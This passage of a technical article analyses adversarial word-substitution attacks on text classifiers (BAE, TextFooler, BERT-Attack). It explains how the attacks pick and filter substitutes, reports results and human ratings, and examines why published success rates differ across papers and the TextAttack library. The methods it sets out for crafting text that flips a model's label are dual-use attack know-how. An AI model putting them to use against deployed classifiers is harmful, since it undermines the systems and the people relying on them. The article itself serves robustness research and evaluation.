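3. It discards stop words, words that are a different part of speech from the original and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms of the original. It also discards candidates that leave the USE similarity below 0.8.
4. It queries the target model with each version that survives and chooses among them as TextFooler does: the most similar version if any flips the label, otherwise the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label.

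BERT's vocabulary also includes fragments of words, which Garg and Ramakrishnan discard, according to correspondence that TextAttack quotes in its documentation.

### The three modes that insert words

BAE-I keeps the original words and adds new ones. It puts a mask to the left or right of an important word, and BERT fills the mask. BAE-R/I either replaces the important word or inserts a new one beside it. BAE-R+I first replaces the word and then inserts another next to the replacement. The part-of-speech filter applies only to replacements, because an inserted word has no original to match.

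The modes that combine replacement and insertion also have a larger search space. If BERT supplies 50 words for each gap, BAE-R/I can consider up to 150 candidates at every word (50 replacements, 50 insertions on the left and 50 on the right), while BAE-R and TextFooler consider at most 50. BAE-R+I can make two changes at every word it visits. TextAttack runs only BAE-R, and OpenAttack, another library of published attacks, does the same by default.

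### Why BERT proposes "bad" for "good"

A word that fits a gap can still change the meaning of the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "the food was good". Once "good" is masked, the remaining words don't indicate whether the opinion is positive or negative, so the language model is likely to predict "bad". In a longer review, other words may reveal the writer's opinion. The risk is greatest when the sentiment depends mostly on one word, and the importance ranking puts such words first.

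The attack's selection rule adds to the problem. Swapping "good" for "bad" probably lowers the classifier's confidence in a positive label more than any harmless synonym would, so the attack will tend to choose "bad" if it passes the filters. "Bad" may also be the only candidate that flips the label.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured what kinds of words BERT proposes. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News items, collected 30 candidates for each from BERT and from counter-fitted embeddings, and looked the candidates up in WordNet.

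| Average number out of 30 candidates | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT, original word masked | BERT, original word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

With the word masked, BERT proposed about one antonym for every 17 words. The rate is probably higher for adjectives in reviews, since news items contain many names and nouns that have no antonym. Chiang and Lee consider nearly everything in the last row unsuitable, which seems too strict because WordNet's synonym sets are narrow and "terrible" for "poor" would probably be in that row. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that BERT supplies more synonyms than the embeddings do.

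The last column corresponds to BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) presented in *BERT-ATTACK* at the same conference as BAE. Like BAE, BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT, but it does not mask the original word. Chiang and Lee reverse the two original papers' descriptions, attributing the masked version to BERT-Attack and the unmasked one to BAE.

### What the filters can catch

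The part-of-speech filter does not remove "bad", because it is an adjective like "good". The antonym filter should remove it, but that filter is used only for sentiment tasks and covers only direct opposites. It can therefore miss "bland", which is not an antonym of "good" but still turns "the food was good" into a complaint.

That leaves the USE check, which is the only filter that considers more than the two words. It is an imperfect safeguard, because a sentence about good food and one about bad food share their topic and all their words but one. The threshold of 0.8 was also less strict in practice than it looks. In the correspondence quoted by TextAttack, Garg and Ramakrishnan explain that they kept most of TextFooler's settings to make the comparison fair, with three consequences:

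- USE compared only a window of 15 words around each change.
- It compared the new version with the text just before that change, so small changes could accumulate, as they can in TextFooler.
- For texts shorter than the window, the threshold was 0.1, which accepts almost anything.

Texts in four of the seven datasets used to test BAE average fewer than 15 words, so the similarity check can have rejected very little there. This probably explains why some of the reported average similarities are below 0.8, which would be impossible if every altered text had to score at least 0.8 against its original. On MPQA, a set of phrases that average three words, BAE-R's average similarity is between 0.74 and 0.76, depending on the target model.

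### The worked example with BAE

The review "a funny and touching film", which the invented classifier labels positive with probability 0.92, shows how this can go wrong. BAE's importance scores rank "touching" first (0.51), as TextFooler's did. BAE-R masks it and uses BERT to fill the gap in "a funny and ... film". The candidates and probabilities below are again invented. Suppose all of BERT's other candidates fail a filter.

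| Candidate | Filters | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| entertaining | passes | 0.93 |
| romantic | passes | 0.84 |
| short | passes | 0.71 |
| boring | passes | 0.24 |
| horror | fails (noun) | |
| very | fails (stop word) | |

Only "boring" flips the label, so the attack stops with "a funny and boring film". It used 10 queries (1 for the original, 5 for the deletions and 4 for the candidates) and changed one of the five words. TextFooler needed 12 queries and changed two words to reach "a humorous and affecting film". BAE-R has the better query count and perturbed-word percentage, but its text is worse, because readers would still call TextFooler's version positive and many would be unsure about BAE-R's. The antonym filter let "boring" through because it is not an antonym of "touching", and the review is too short for the USE check to matter.

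BERT did avoid the kind of mistake that Garg and Ramakrishnan criticize. All four remaining candidates can describe a film, whereas the candidates from the embeddings included "tactile".

BAE-I could do better here by inserting "horror", which failed as a replacement because it is a noun. Suppose "a funny and touching horror film" has a positive probability of 0.41. The label flips, and readers would still take the review as positive, although it now describes a different genre. BAE-R/I would find both successes and choose the one with the higher USE similarity, probably the insertion because it keeps all the original words.

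### TextFooler and BAE-R side by side

| | TextFooler | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance | Fall in the correct label's probability on deletion, plus the rise of the new label if it changes | Fall in the correct label's probability on deletion |
| Source of candidates | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | BERT's 50 most likely words for the gap |
| Minimum similarity between the two words | Yes | No |
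| Part-of-speech filter | Yes | Yes |
| Stop words | Never replaced | Never used as replacements |
| Antonyms | Embeddings push them away | Filtered out in sentiment tasks |
| Sentence similarity | USE | USE |
| Choice among candidates | Most similar if any flips the label, otherwise most damaging | Same |

Both attacks use the same greedy search, apart from the small difference in importance scores. TextAttack runs them with the same search procedure and changes only the transformation and the constraints. A difference in their results therefore mostly reflects which words each attack may choose from, rather than how well it searches.

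The most important difference is that TextFooler only uses replacements that are close to the original word in the embedding space, whatever the sentence. BAE-R sets no minimum similarity between the two words, so any word that fits the gap is a candidate unless a filter removes it.

The attacks also treat stop words differently. TextFooler doesn't replace them, while BAE filters them out of BERT's suggestions. In one published example, BAE-R/I changes "we had perfect service" to "we needed perfect service", although "had" is on the NLTK list of stop words. It also inserts "but", which is on the same list and should have been removed by the filter.

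### Results on seven datasets

Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler and the four modes of BAE against an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT. Four of their datasets (MR, Amazon, Yelp and IMDB) concern sentiment. The last three are small sets of single sentences, with 100 for testing in each, rather than the full reviews that Jin and colleagues used. MPQA contains short phrases that express positive or negative opinions. Subj contains sentences labeled as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions labeled with one of six types.

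These are the results with BERT as the target model. Each cell gives after-attack accuracy, with the average USE similarity in brackets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% (0.787) | 36.0% (0.772) | 20.0% (0.922) | 11.0% (0.899) | 14.0% (0.830) |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% (0.833) | 31.0% (0.856) | 25.0% (0.936) | 16.0% (0.916) | 12.0% (0.871) |
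| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% (0.877) | 46.0% (0.835) | 31.0% (0.929) | 22.0% (0.909) | 16.0% (0.856) |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% (0.902) | 44.1% (0.871) | 32.1% (0.958) | 20.3% (0.941) | 19.2% (0.917) |
| MPQA | 90.7% | 36.2% (0.761) | 43.9% (0.764) | 33.5% (0.862) | 24.5% (0.826) | 24.3% (0.766) |
| Subj | 97.0% | 69.5% (0.858) | 77.2% (0.828) | 74.6% (0.918) | 64.0% (0.903) | 58.5% (0.875) |
| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% (0.866) | 37.2% (0.824) | 32.2% (0.931) | 23.6% (0.908) | 20.2% (0.825) |

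Against BERT, TextFooler lowers accuracy more than BAE-R on every dataset except TREC. On MR, TextFooler's attack success rate is 64.0%, compared with 48.3% for BAE-R. BAE-R also has lower average similarity on five of the seven datasets, all but Yelp and MPQA. These results, from the paper's table, conflict with its summary that BAE is almost always more effective than TextFooler and that all BAE modes have higher average similarity.

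Some of these gaps are small, such as the one on Yelp, which is four sentences out of 100. The gaps on MR (13 points) and Subj (8 points) are more reliable because each test set has about 1,000 texts.

The similarity comparison is probably biased in BAE-R's favor. On four of the five datasets where BAE-R's average similarity is lower than TextFooler's, it also succeeded on fewer texts, which would normally raise its average by leaving out the harder ones.

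The summary fits the results much better for the other two target models. The next table shows on how many of the seven datasets each mode did better than TextFooler.

| Mode | Lower accuracy: LSTM | Lower accuracy: convolutional network | Lower accuracy: BERT | Higher similarity: LSTM | Higher similarity: convolutional network | Higher similarity: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | 6 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
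| BAE-I | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| BAE-R/I | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| BAE-R+I | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In every comparison, BAE-R/I and BAE-R+I lowered accuracy more than TextFooler did, and BAE-R/I also had higher similarity than TextFooler. BAE-R+I was the strongest mode in all but one case, the Amazon sentences with BERT, where accuracy fell to 11% with BAE-R/I and 14% with BAE-R+I.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also report that BAE lowers accuracy by 40 to 80 points, but on Subj with BERT as the target model, the drop ranges from 19.8 points for BAE-R to 38.5 for BAE-R+I.

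### Why BAE-R might be weaker against BERT

Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that TextFooler is sometimes stronger than BAE-R against BERT. They suggest this is because the attack and the classifier both start from the same model. BAE-R takes its candidate words from pretrained BERT, and the classifier is BERT after further training on labelled texts. A word that BERT predicts for the gap may barely change the classifier's internal representation of the text, and so may not change its answer.

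The results are consistent with this explanation. Under BAE-R, BERT keeps a higher accuracy than both other models on six of the seven datasets. Under TextFooler, it does so on only three, so its resistance seems stronger against words that BERT proposed. But Garg and Ramakrishnan did not test the explanation, for example by taking candidates from a different language model.

BERT-Attack provides some evidence that shared parameters do not prevent a strong attack. Like BAE, it uses BERT to attack a BERT classifier. Li, Ma and colleagues report that it reduces accuracy on full-length IMDB reviews to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, while changing 4.4% of the words instead of 6.1%. Unlike BAE, however, BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible and has no part-of-speech check.

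The other two target models may be another cause. Garg and Ramakrishnan's LSTM and convolutional network take their input as counter-fitted embeddings, the kind of vectors that TextFooler uses to find substitutes, so a substitute close to the original in that space barely changes the model's input. This may have weakened TextFooler against these models, which would make BAE-R look strong by comparison. Jin and colleagues gave their versions ordinary word vectors, and TextFooler reduced the LSTM's accuracy on MR to 3.1%, compared with 25.5% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's test, though other settings differed as well.

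If both explanations are right, each attack is at a disadvantage against models built on the same resource that supplies its candidate words. BAE-R's wins over TextFooler in nearly every comparison on the LSTM and the convolutional network would then be weaker evidence for its method than they first appear.

### Replacing compared with inserting

To separate the contributions of the two operations, Garg and Ramakrishnan looked for texts that BAE-R/I could attack successfully but a single-operation mode could not. The figures are percentages of all test texts.

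| Target model and dataset | BAE-R/I succeeds, BAE-R fails | BAE-R/I succeeds, BAE-I fails | BAE-R/I succeeds, both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MR | 15.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| LSTM, Subj | 14.4% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| LSTM, TREC | 16.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network, MR | 12.4% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Convolutional network, Subj | 16.2% | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Convolutional network, TREC | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
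| BERT, MR | 24.3% | 12.9% | 5.7% |
| BERT, Subj | 13.9% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| BERT, TREC | 14.0% | 8.6% | 2.4% |

The first column is larger than the second in every row, so adding insertion to a replacement attack helped more than adding replacement to an insertion attack. Subj, the hardest dataset to attack, has the largest share of texts that needed both operations.

The experiment shows that BAE-R's greedy search failed on the texts in the first column. Garg and Ramakrishnan interpret these as texts that an attack can break only with an insertion, but a different search might have found a combination of replacements that works.

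The greedy search can do worse when it has more options. On TREC with the LSTM, accuracy was 18.0% after BAE-I and 20.4% after BAE-R/I, although BAE-R/I can make every insertion that BAE-I can. The table shows that BAE-R/I succeeded and BAE-I failed on 1.6% of the questions. Since accuracy was still lower after BAE-I, the reverse must have happened on 4.0%, or 20 of the 500 questions. On each of these 20, BAE-R/I presumably chose a replacement that looked better at that step but did not lead to a successful attack.

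Insertion also raises the similarity scores. BAE-I has the highest average of the four modes in every comparison, which Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute to its keeping every original word in its original order. BAE-R+I always scores higher than BAE-R. They infer that insertions offset some of the damage from replacements, but the human ratings do not support this inference.

### Limits on the number of changes

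BAE's main results do not include query counts or the average percentage of words changed, both of which Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler. This matters most for combined modes such as BAE-R+I, whose higher success rate might come from better candidates or simply from more changes and queries. Accuracy and similarity alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Garg and Ramakrishnan plot accuracy against a cap on changes, counting replacements and insertions together as a percentage of the original length. On TREC, all the BAE modes are consistently stronger than TextFooler at the same cap. The target models stay fairly accurate until the cap reaches about 20%, and accuracy falls little further once it exceeds 40% to 50%. TREC questions average fewer than eight words, so a typical question can have one change under a 20% cap and three or four under a 50% cap.

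These curves make a fairer comparison than the main table because every attack has the same limit. But the main text shows them only for TREC, the one dataset on which BAE-R also beats TextFooler against BERT without a limit. The curves for the other six datasets are in the appendix. On those datasets, any lead BAE-R has against BERT must disappear once the limit is loose enough, because the main results show no such lead without one.

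A cap on changes also does not limit the number of queries, so BAE-R/I can test many more candidates than TextFooler before making the same number of changes.

### Examples and human ratings

The published examples show both the advantage of BERT's suggestions and their limits. The first original is "This film offers many delights and surprises".

| Attack | Altered text | Changes |
|---|---|---|
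| TextFooler | This flick citations disparate revel and surprises | 4 replacements |
| BAE-R | This movie offers enough delights and surprises | 2 replacements |
| BAE-I | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises | 3 insertions |
| BAE-R/I | This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises | 3 replacements, 1 insertion |
| BAE-R+I | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises | 1 replacement, 2 insertions |

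TextFooler's version is barely English. BAE-R's reads naturally, although "enough" is less enthusiastic than "many". BAE-R/I's has a grammatical error. BAE-I and BAE-R+I both make the review more positive, so the classifier is clearly wrong to change its label to negative.

Garg and Ramakrishnan argue that being able to insert words lets an attack succeed with fewer changes, but in this example BAE-R made the fewest. In a second example, a compliment to a restaurant server, BAE-R again needed two changes, while BAE-R/I and BAE-R+I each needed three. BAE-R+I changed "great" and "perfect" to "decent" and "adequate", which makes the compliment much weaker.

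For the human evaluation, three annotators read 100 original texts from each of three datasets, shuffled together with the altered versions that had fooled BERT. They first labeled the sentiment of each text. The following table shows how often they were correct.

| Dataset | Original texts | BAE-R | BAE-R+I | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.7% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| IMDB | 90.3% | 84.3% | 79.3% | 83.1% |
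| MR | 93.3% | 84.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |

BAE-R outperforms TextFooler on all three datasets, but by only 1.2 points on IMDB. BAE-R fooled BERT on 39 of the 100 sentences in the IMDB test set, so that lead is about half a sentence. The lead on Amazon is larger. BAE-R+I falls below TextFooler on IMDB.

The annotators also rated how natural each text seemed, from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly original), after reading 50 other original texts to learn what the data normally looked like. BAE-R scored higher than TextFooler on every dataset. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute TextFooler's lower scores to its long and needlessly complex synonyms.

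BAE-R also did better than BAE-R+I in both tests, although BAE-R+I always had the higher USE similarity. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that USE is a poor measure of whether a text has kept its meaning. This conclusion weakens their own argument based on the similarity scores. Like those scores, the ratings come from different texts for each attack, because only successful alterations were available to rate.

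Even in the best of these results, a sizeable share of the successes are doubtful. On MR, annotators disagreed with the official label on 15.4% of BAE-R's altered texts, compared with 6.7% of the originals. A text can also keep its sentiment label but change in meaning, since "decent" and "great" are both positive but express quite different opinions. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people whether individual substitutions preserved meaning, and BAE's received the lowest ratings of the four attacks they compared.

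## Why the same attack gets different numbers: datasets, thresholds and software

The table below gives four published success rates for TextFooler against BERT on MR, a dataset of single-sentence film reviews. They range from 64.0% to 91.1%. The latest is from *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022), which used TextFooler as a baseline for a new attack.

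| Source | Texts | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Perturbed words | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 1,000 | 86.0% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 1,067 | 85.3% | 64.0% | not given | 0.902 | not given |
| Morris and colleagues | 1,000 | not given | 91.1% | 18.9% | not given | 77 |
| Lee and colleagues | 500 | 83.4% | 88.7% | 20.0% | not given | 115 |

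The success rates in the first two rows follow from the published accuracies. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* also reports a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler on MR. That figure and the ones beside it for IMDB and Yelp match Jin and colleagues' results, so Morris and colleagues probably took all three from the original paper. The 91.1% comes from their own run.

Sampling error explains only a little of the spread, because with these sample sizes each success rate has a margin of error of about two or three percentage points. The 86.6% and 88.7% could therefore reflect equally strong attacks, but the 64.0% is much too low for sampling error to explain.

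Some differences between the runs are documented. The groups used different trained copies of BERT, and the attack programs use different thresholds. MR has no official test set, so researchers set aside a tenth of it themselves, and they may not all choose the same tenth. But nobody has changed these things one at a time, so how much each contributes can only be inferred.

### Datasets that share a name

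The TextFooler paper (Jin et al.) and the BAE paper (Garg and Ramakrishnan) both report results on MR, IMDB and Yelp, but only MR is the same dataset in both.

| Dataset | Source | Average words | Training texts | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Jin and colleagues | 20 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| MR | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 20 | 9,595 | 1,067 |
| IMDB | Jin and colleagues | 215 | 25,000 | 1,000 |
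| IMDB | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 18 | 900 | 100 |
| Yelp | Jin and colleagues | 152 | 560,000 | 1,000 |
| Yelp | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 12 | 900 | 100 |

Garg and Ramakrishnan took their IMDB and Yelp texts from a public collection called Sentiment Labelled Sentences. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on "IMDB" is 85.0% in Jin and colleagues' paper and 62.4% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. This gap can't be attributed to the attack, because the two runs differ in almost everything else. A 215-word review has many more words to replace than an 18-word sentence, and a classifier trained on 900 sentences is a different target from one trained on 25,000 reviews.

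Garg and Ramakrishnan also used the test texts to decide when to stop training their classifiers. This tends to make clean accuracy higher than it would be on new texts, and the effect is probably larger when there are only 100 test texts.

At least one published comparison has confused two datasets that share a name. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the software library of that name, lists BAE's published success rate of 45.9% against BERT on IMDB next to 55.6% from its own run. The published figure is for the short sentences. The 55.6% must be for full reviews, because the attack changed only 3.2% of the words on average, and replacing a single word in an 18-word sentence changes 5.6%.

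### How much 100 test texts can show

After TextFooler's attack, Garg and Ramakrishnan's BERT classifier still labelled 32 of the 100 IMDB sentences correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 100), or 4.7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. On MR, with 1,067 sentences, the margin is 2.8 points. The success rate is less certain than the accuracy because it is calculated only from the texts the classifier got right before the attack. On IMDB it is 53 out of 85, with a margin of about 10 points.

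The difference between two attacks is even less certain. BERT correctly classified 27 of the Yelp sentences after TextFooler and 31 after BAE-R. If these results came from separate samples of 100, the four-point difference would have a margin of error of almost 13 points.

Both attacks ran on the same sentences, so a paired test can compare them. The usual choice for this kind of data is McNemar's test, which counts only sentences on which exactly one attack succeeds, because the others don't help to decide which attack is stronger. If the attacks are equally strong, each should succeed on about half of the sentences counted.

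Lee and colleagues give the counts needed for such a test in one comparison, between PWWS and their new attack. The target model was an LSTM that correctly classified 452 of 500 AG's News items.

| | New attack succeeds | New attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS succeeds | 349 | 5 |
| PWWS fails | 27 | 71 |

The success rates are 78.3% for PWWS and 83.2% for the new attack. If the two rates came from separate samples, equally strong attacks would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, which most researchers would consider inconclusive. The paired test uses only the 32 disagreements, which split 27 to 5. Equally strong attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 9,000 tries, so the new attack is almost certainly stronger on texts like these.

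On Yelp, however, even a paired comparison would give only weak evidence of a difference. In the best case for TextFooler, it would have broken four sentences that BAE-R missed, and BAE-R would have broken none that TextFooler missed. If the two attacks were equally effective, all four sentences would still favor the same attack one time in eight.

On IMDB, TextFooler broke 14 more sentences than BAE-R, but whether that difference is real depends on how many sentences both attacks broke. If TextFooler broke everything that BAE-R did and 14 more, the difference is clearly real. If their successes overlapped as little as the totals allow, TextFooler alone broke 46 sentences and BAE-R alone broke 32, and chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in seven. Garg and Ramakrishnan don't report the overlap, so readers can't test whether the difference is due to chance.

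### How TextAttack builds an attack

Morris and colleagues wrote the TextAttack library because researchers tested their attacks on different texts and target models, and because rebuilding an attack from its paper was slow and error-prone. Papers often left out small details that affect the results. At publication, the library had 16 attacks and 82 trained models, and users could run any attack with one command.

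TextAttack assembles each attack from four components: a transformation that proposes changed texts, a list of constraints, a search method and a goal function. The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded and scores its progress. For TextFooler and BAE, the attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and its score rises as the probability of the correct label falls.

An attack recipe specifies a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method, with their settings. The recipes for TextFooler and BAE share a goal function and a search method, which makes them easier to compare but may make them slightly less faithful to the originals. The shared goal function scores only the correct label, so the TextFooler recipe probably omits the original's extra term for deletions that change the predicted label. This would make no difference on MR, which has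 two labels, but it could change how words are ranked on AG's News, which has four.

### Settings in the papers and in the recipes

Morris and colleagues also listed each recipe's settings as of 2020. The next table compares them with the settings in the original papers. The details of BAE's window come from correspondence quoted in TextAttack's documentation.

| Setting | TextFooler, paper | TextFooler, recipe | BAE, paper or correspondence | BAE, recipe |
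|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity between words | 0.7 | 0.5 | none | none |
| Part of speech | must match | must match, but nouns and verbs can swap | must match for replacements | must match, but nouns and verbs can swap |
| Sentence similarity threshold | not given | 0.841 | 0.8 | 0.936 |
| Text used for comparison | original in the prose, current in the pseudocode | current | current | original |
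| Window for the similarity check | not given | 15 words | 15 words | 15 words |
| Texts shorter than the window | not given | no check | threshold of 0.1 | no check |
| Antonym filter | none | none | sentiment tasks only | none |
| Stop words | never replaced | never replaced | never used as replacements | never replaced |
| Operations | replace | replace | replace, insert or both | replace |

The TextFooler recipe's lower word threshold allows more substitutions than the published one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, by Morris and colleagues, also gives 0.5 as TextFooler's threshold. If Jin and colleagues' results come from their released code, which uses 0.5, a researcher who rebuilt the attack from the paper would get fewer candidates and probably a lower success rate.

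The BAE recipe differs from the original in more ways, and the differences don't all affect the success rate in the same direction. It omits the antonym filter, so it can replace "good" with "bad" if the similarity check allows it. This should raise the success rate and lower the quality of the altered texts. The recipe also compares each new version with the original text rather than the current one, which limits how far small changes can accumulate within a window. Because TextAttack runs only BAE-R, its "BAE" results can't be compared with the published figures for BAE-R+I, which are usually much stronger.

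Using a 15-word window makes each similarity check stricter for long texts. Replacing one word in a 215-word review barely moves the vector for the whole text, so almost any substitute would pass. In a 15-word window, the same word is a fifteenth of the text, so a substitute is more likely to fail. However, the windowed check doesn't measure how much the review has changed overall.

Both recipes skip the similarity check when the text is shorter than the window. MR sentences average 20 words, so some of them are not checked. The recipes would skip the check for most of Garg and Ramakrishnan's Yelp sentences, which average 12 words.

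### Three scales for sentence similarity

The recipes' sentence thresholds, 0.840845057 and 0.936338023 in full, equal 1 − 0.5/π and 1 − 0.2/π, which suggests that they were converted to angular similarity rather than chosen by trial. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between two sentence vectors. It ranges from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

Morris and colleagues do not explain the values in their paper. The most likely explanation is that the original programs computed 1 − θ without dividing the angle θ by π. On that scale, the TextFooler threshold becomes 0.5 and the BAE threshold becomes 0.8. Garg and Ramakrishnan also published 0.8 as the BAE threshold, although they describe it as a cosine similarity.

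The TextFooler recipe applies its converted threshold as an angular similarity. The BAE recipe labels its threshold as a cosine, which allows a larger angle than the same value would as an angular similarity. The table below shows how much the choice of scale matters.

| Threshold | Largest angle allowed | Cosine | 1 − θ/π | 1 − θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler recipe | 28.6° | 0.878 | 0.841 | 0.50 |
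| BAE paper, read as a cosine | 36.9° | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.36 |
| BAE recipe, as labelled | 20.6° | 0.936 | 0.886 | 0.64 |
| BAE recipe, if the value is angular | 11.5° | 0.980 | 0.936 | 0.80 |

If this explanation is right, there are three possible versions of BAE's check. The original program's is the strictest, the recipe's is looser, and a literal reading of the paper gives the loosest.

The choice of scale may also explain the gap between the similarity scores of 0.65 and 0.902 in the first table. A cosine of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of 49 degrees. If Jin and colleagues instead reported 1 − θ, with θ in radians, 0.65 corresponds to an angle of 20 degrees and a cosine of 0.94. That is higher than Garg and Ramakrishnan's 0.902, if theirs is a true cosine. This is a guess, since Jin and colleagues describe their score as a cosine similarity.

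Stricter filtering is the other plausible explanation. Garg and Ramakrishnan may have run TextFooler with the threshold of 0.8 that they used for BAE, instead of 0.5. On the 1 − θ scale, that would reduce the largest angle allowed from 28.6 to 11.5 degrees. A stricter check should raise the average similarity and lower the success rate, and their run differs from Jin and colleagues' in both ways. When Jin and colleagues removed the check, the average similarity fell and the success rate rose.

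Both explanations could be true. A different scale would affect only the similarity scores, so something else must have caused the gap of almost 23 points in the success rate. Stricter filtering is the best candidate, but Garg and Ramakrishnan don't state TextFooler's settings separately, so this remains uncertain.

### Why the query counts differ

The number of queries on MR ranges from 77 to 166. Querying the original sentence and its deletions takes about 20 of these, so most of the difference must come from how many substitutes each program tests. Dividing the remaining queries by the average number of changed words gives a rough comparison:

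| Source | Queries after ranking | Changed words | Queries per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 145 | 3.3 | 43 |
| Lee and colleagues | 96 | 3.6 | 26 |
| Morris and colleagues | 56 | 3.8 | 15 |

These figures are rough partly because the attack also tests substitutes for words that it then leaves unchanged. Still, 43 is close to the maximum of 50 candidates per word, which suggests that Jin and colleagues' program queried the target model before checking similarity, as the prose of their paper describes. The later runs may have checked similarity first and queried only the surviving candidates, which would take far fewer queries.

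Jin and colleagues' run without the similarity check supports this reading. If their program had queried only the candidates that passed the check, removing it should have left more candidates to query for each word. Instead, queries per changed word fell from 43 to 37.

The average number of queries also depends on which texts are counted. Lee and colleagues average over all the texts they attacked, including failures, while Morris and colleagues do not state which texts their average of 77 covers. If it covers only successful attacks, that could explain part of the gap between 77 and 115. To explain all of it, Lee and colleagues' failed attacks would need to average more than 400 queries, which seems high for 18-word sentences.

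The same attack can also get different figures depending on how texts that the target model already misclassifies are counted. Lee and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 83 of the 500 sentences before any attack, and their average of 115 queries covers the other 417. Including the 83 at one query each would lower the average to 96, and counting them as failed attacks would lower the success rate from 88.7% to 74.0%.

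TextAttack also caches the target model's output for every text it examines, and whether the text met the constraints, so it doesn't repeat the computation if the same text comes up again. Morris and colleagues report that caching makes Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack five times as fast. For an attack like that, the query count could depend heavily on whether it includes repeated texts. Counting repeats should hardly affect the totals for TextFooler and BAE-R, which visit each word once and rarely produce the same text twice. Caching is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 166 queries to 77.

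### Reproducing the published success rates

Morris and colleagues compared the success rates of their recipes with the published rates. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset except IMDB, where they used 100 because some of the slower attacks would have taken more than four days on 1,000. The table also includes Lee and colleagues' results for the same kinds of target model.

| Attack | Target model, dataset | Original paper | TextAttack | Lee and colleagues |
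|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | LSTM, MR | 96.2% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| TextFooler | LSTM, AG's News | 95.8% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.6% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG's News | 86.7% | 79.5% | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100% | 98.9% |
| BAE-R | LSTM, MR | 70.2% | 74.4% | not tested |
| BAE-R | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% | 81.3% |
| BAE-R | BERT, AG's News | not tested | 16.9% | 53.7% |
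| BAE-R | BERT, IMDB | 45.9% (short sentences) | 55.6% | 95.2% |

The TextFooler results agree well for the LSTMs and for BERT on MR. The main exception is BERT on IMDB, where the success rate rose from 85.0% in the original result to 100% in TextAttack. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The TextAttack figure comes from only about 90 correctly classified reviews, but an attack with a true success rate of 85% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on all of them. Lee and colleagues also found a high rate, 98.9% on 457 reviews. Neither group explains the difference from the original result.

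Success rates can also differ between runs that use the same library. TextFooler's success rate on MR is 88.7% in the TextAttack paper and 91.1% in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*. Three researchers worked on both papers, and both runs used TextAttack, BERT and 1,000 MR sentences. The 2.4-point difference could come from a different trained copy of BERT, different test sentences or a different version of the software.

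The BAE results vary much more. On MR with BERT as the target model, the published success rate is 48.3%, TextAttack's is 61.5% and Lee and colleagues' is 81.3%. The missing antonym filter may account for part of the increase from 48.3% to 61.5%. The further increase to 81.3% is harder to explain because Lee and colleagues do not describe their BAE settings. On AG's News, their version changed 23.1% of the words on average, compared with 7.4% for TextAttack's, and succeeded about three times as often. A looser similarity check could explain both differences, because it would let the attack keep replacing words where a stricter version runs out of candidates.

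For the LSTM, Morris and colleagues offer a different explanation. They expected TextAttack's models to be less robust to synonyms from the counter-fitted embedding space, because those models use ordinary embeddings while Garg and Ramakrishnan's used counter-fitted ones. This explanation fits TextFooler better than BAE, because TextFooler takes its substitutes from that space while BAE takes its from BERT.

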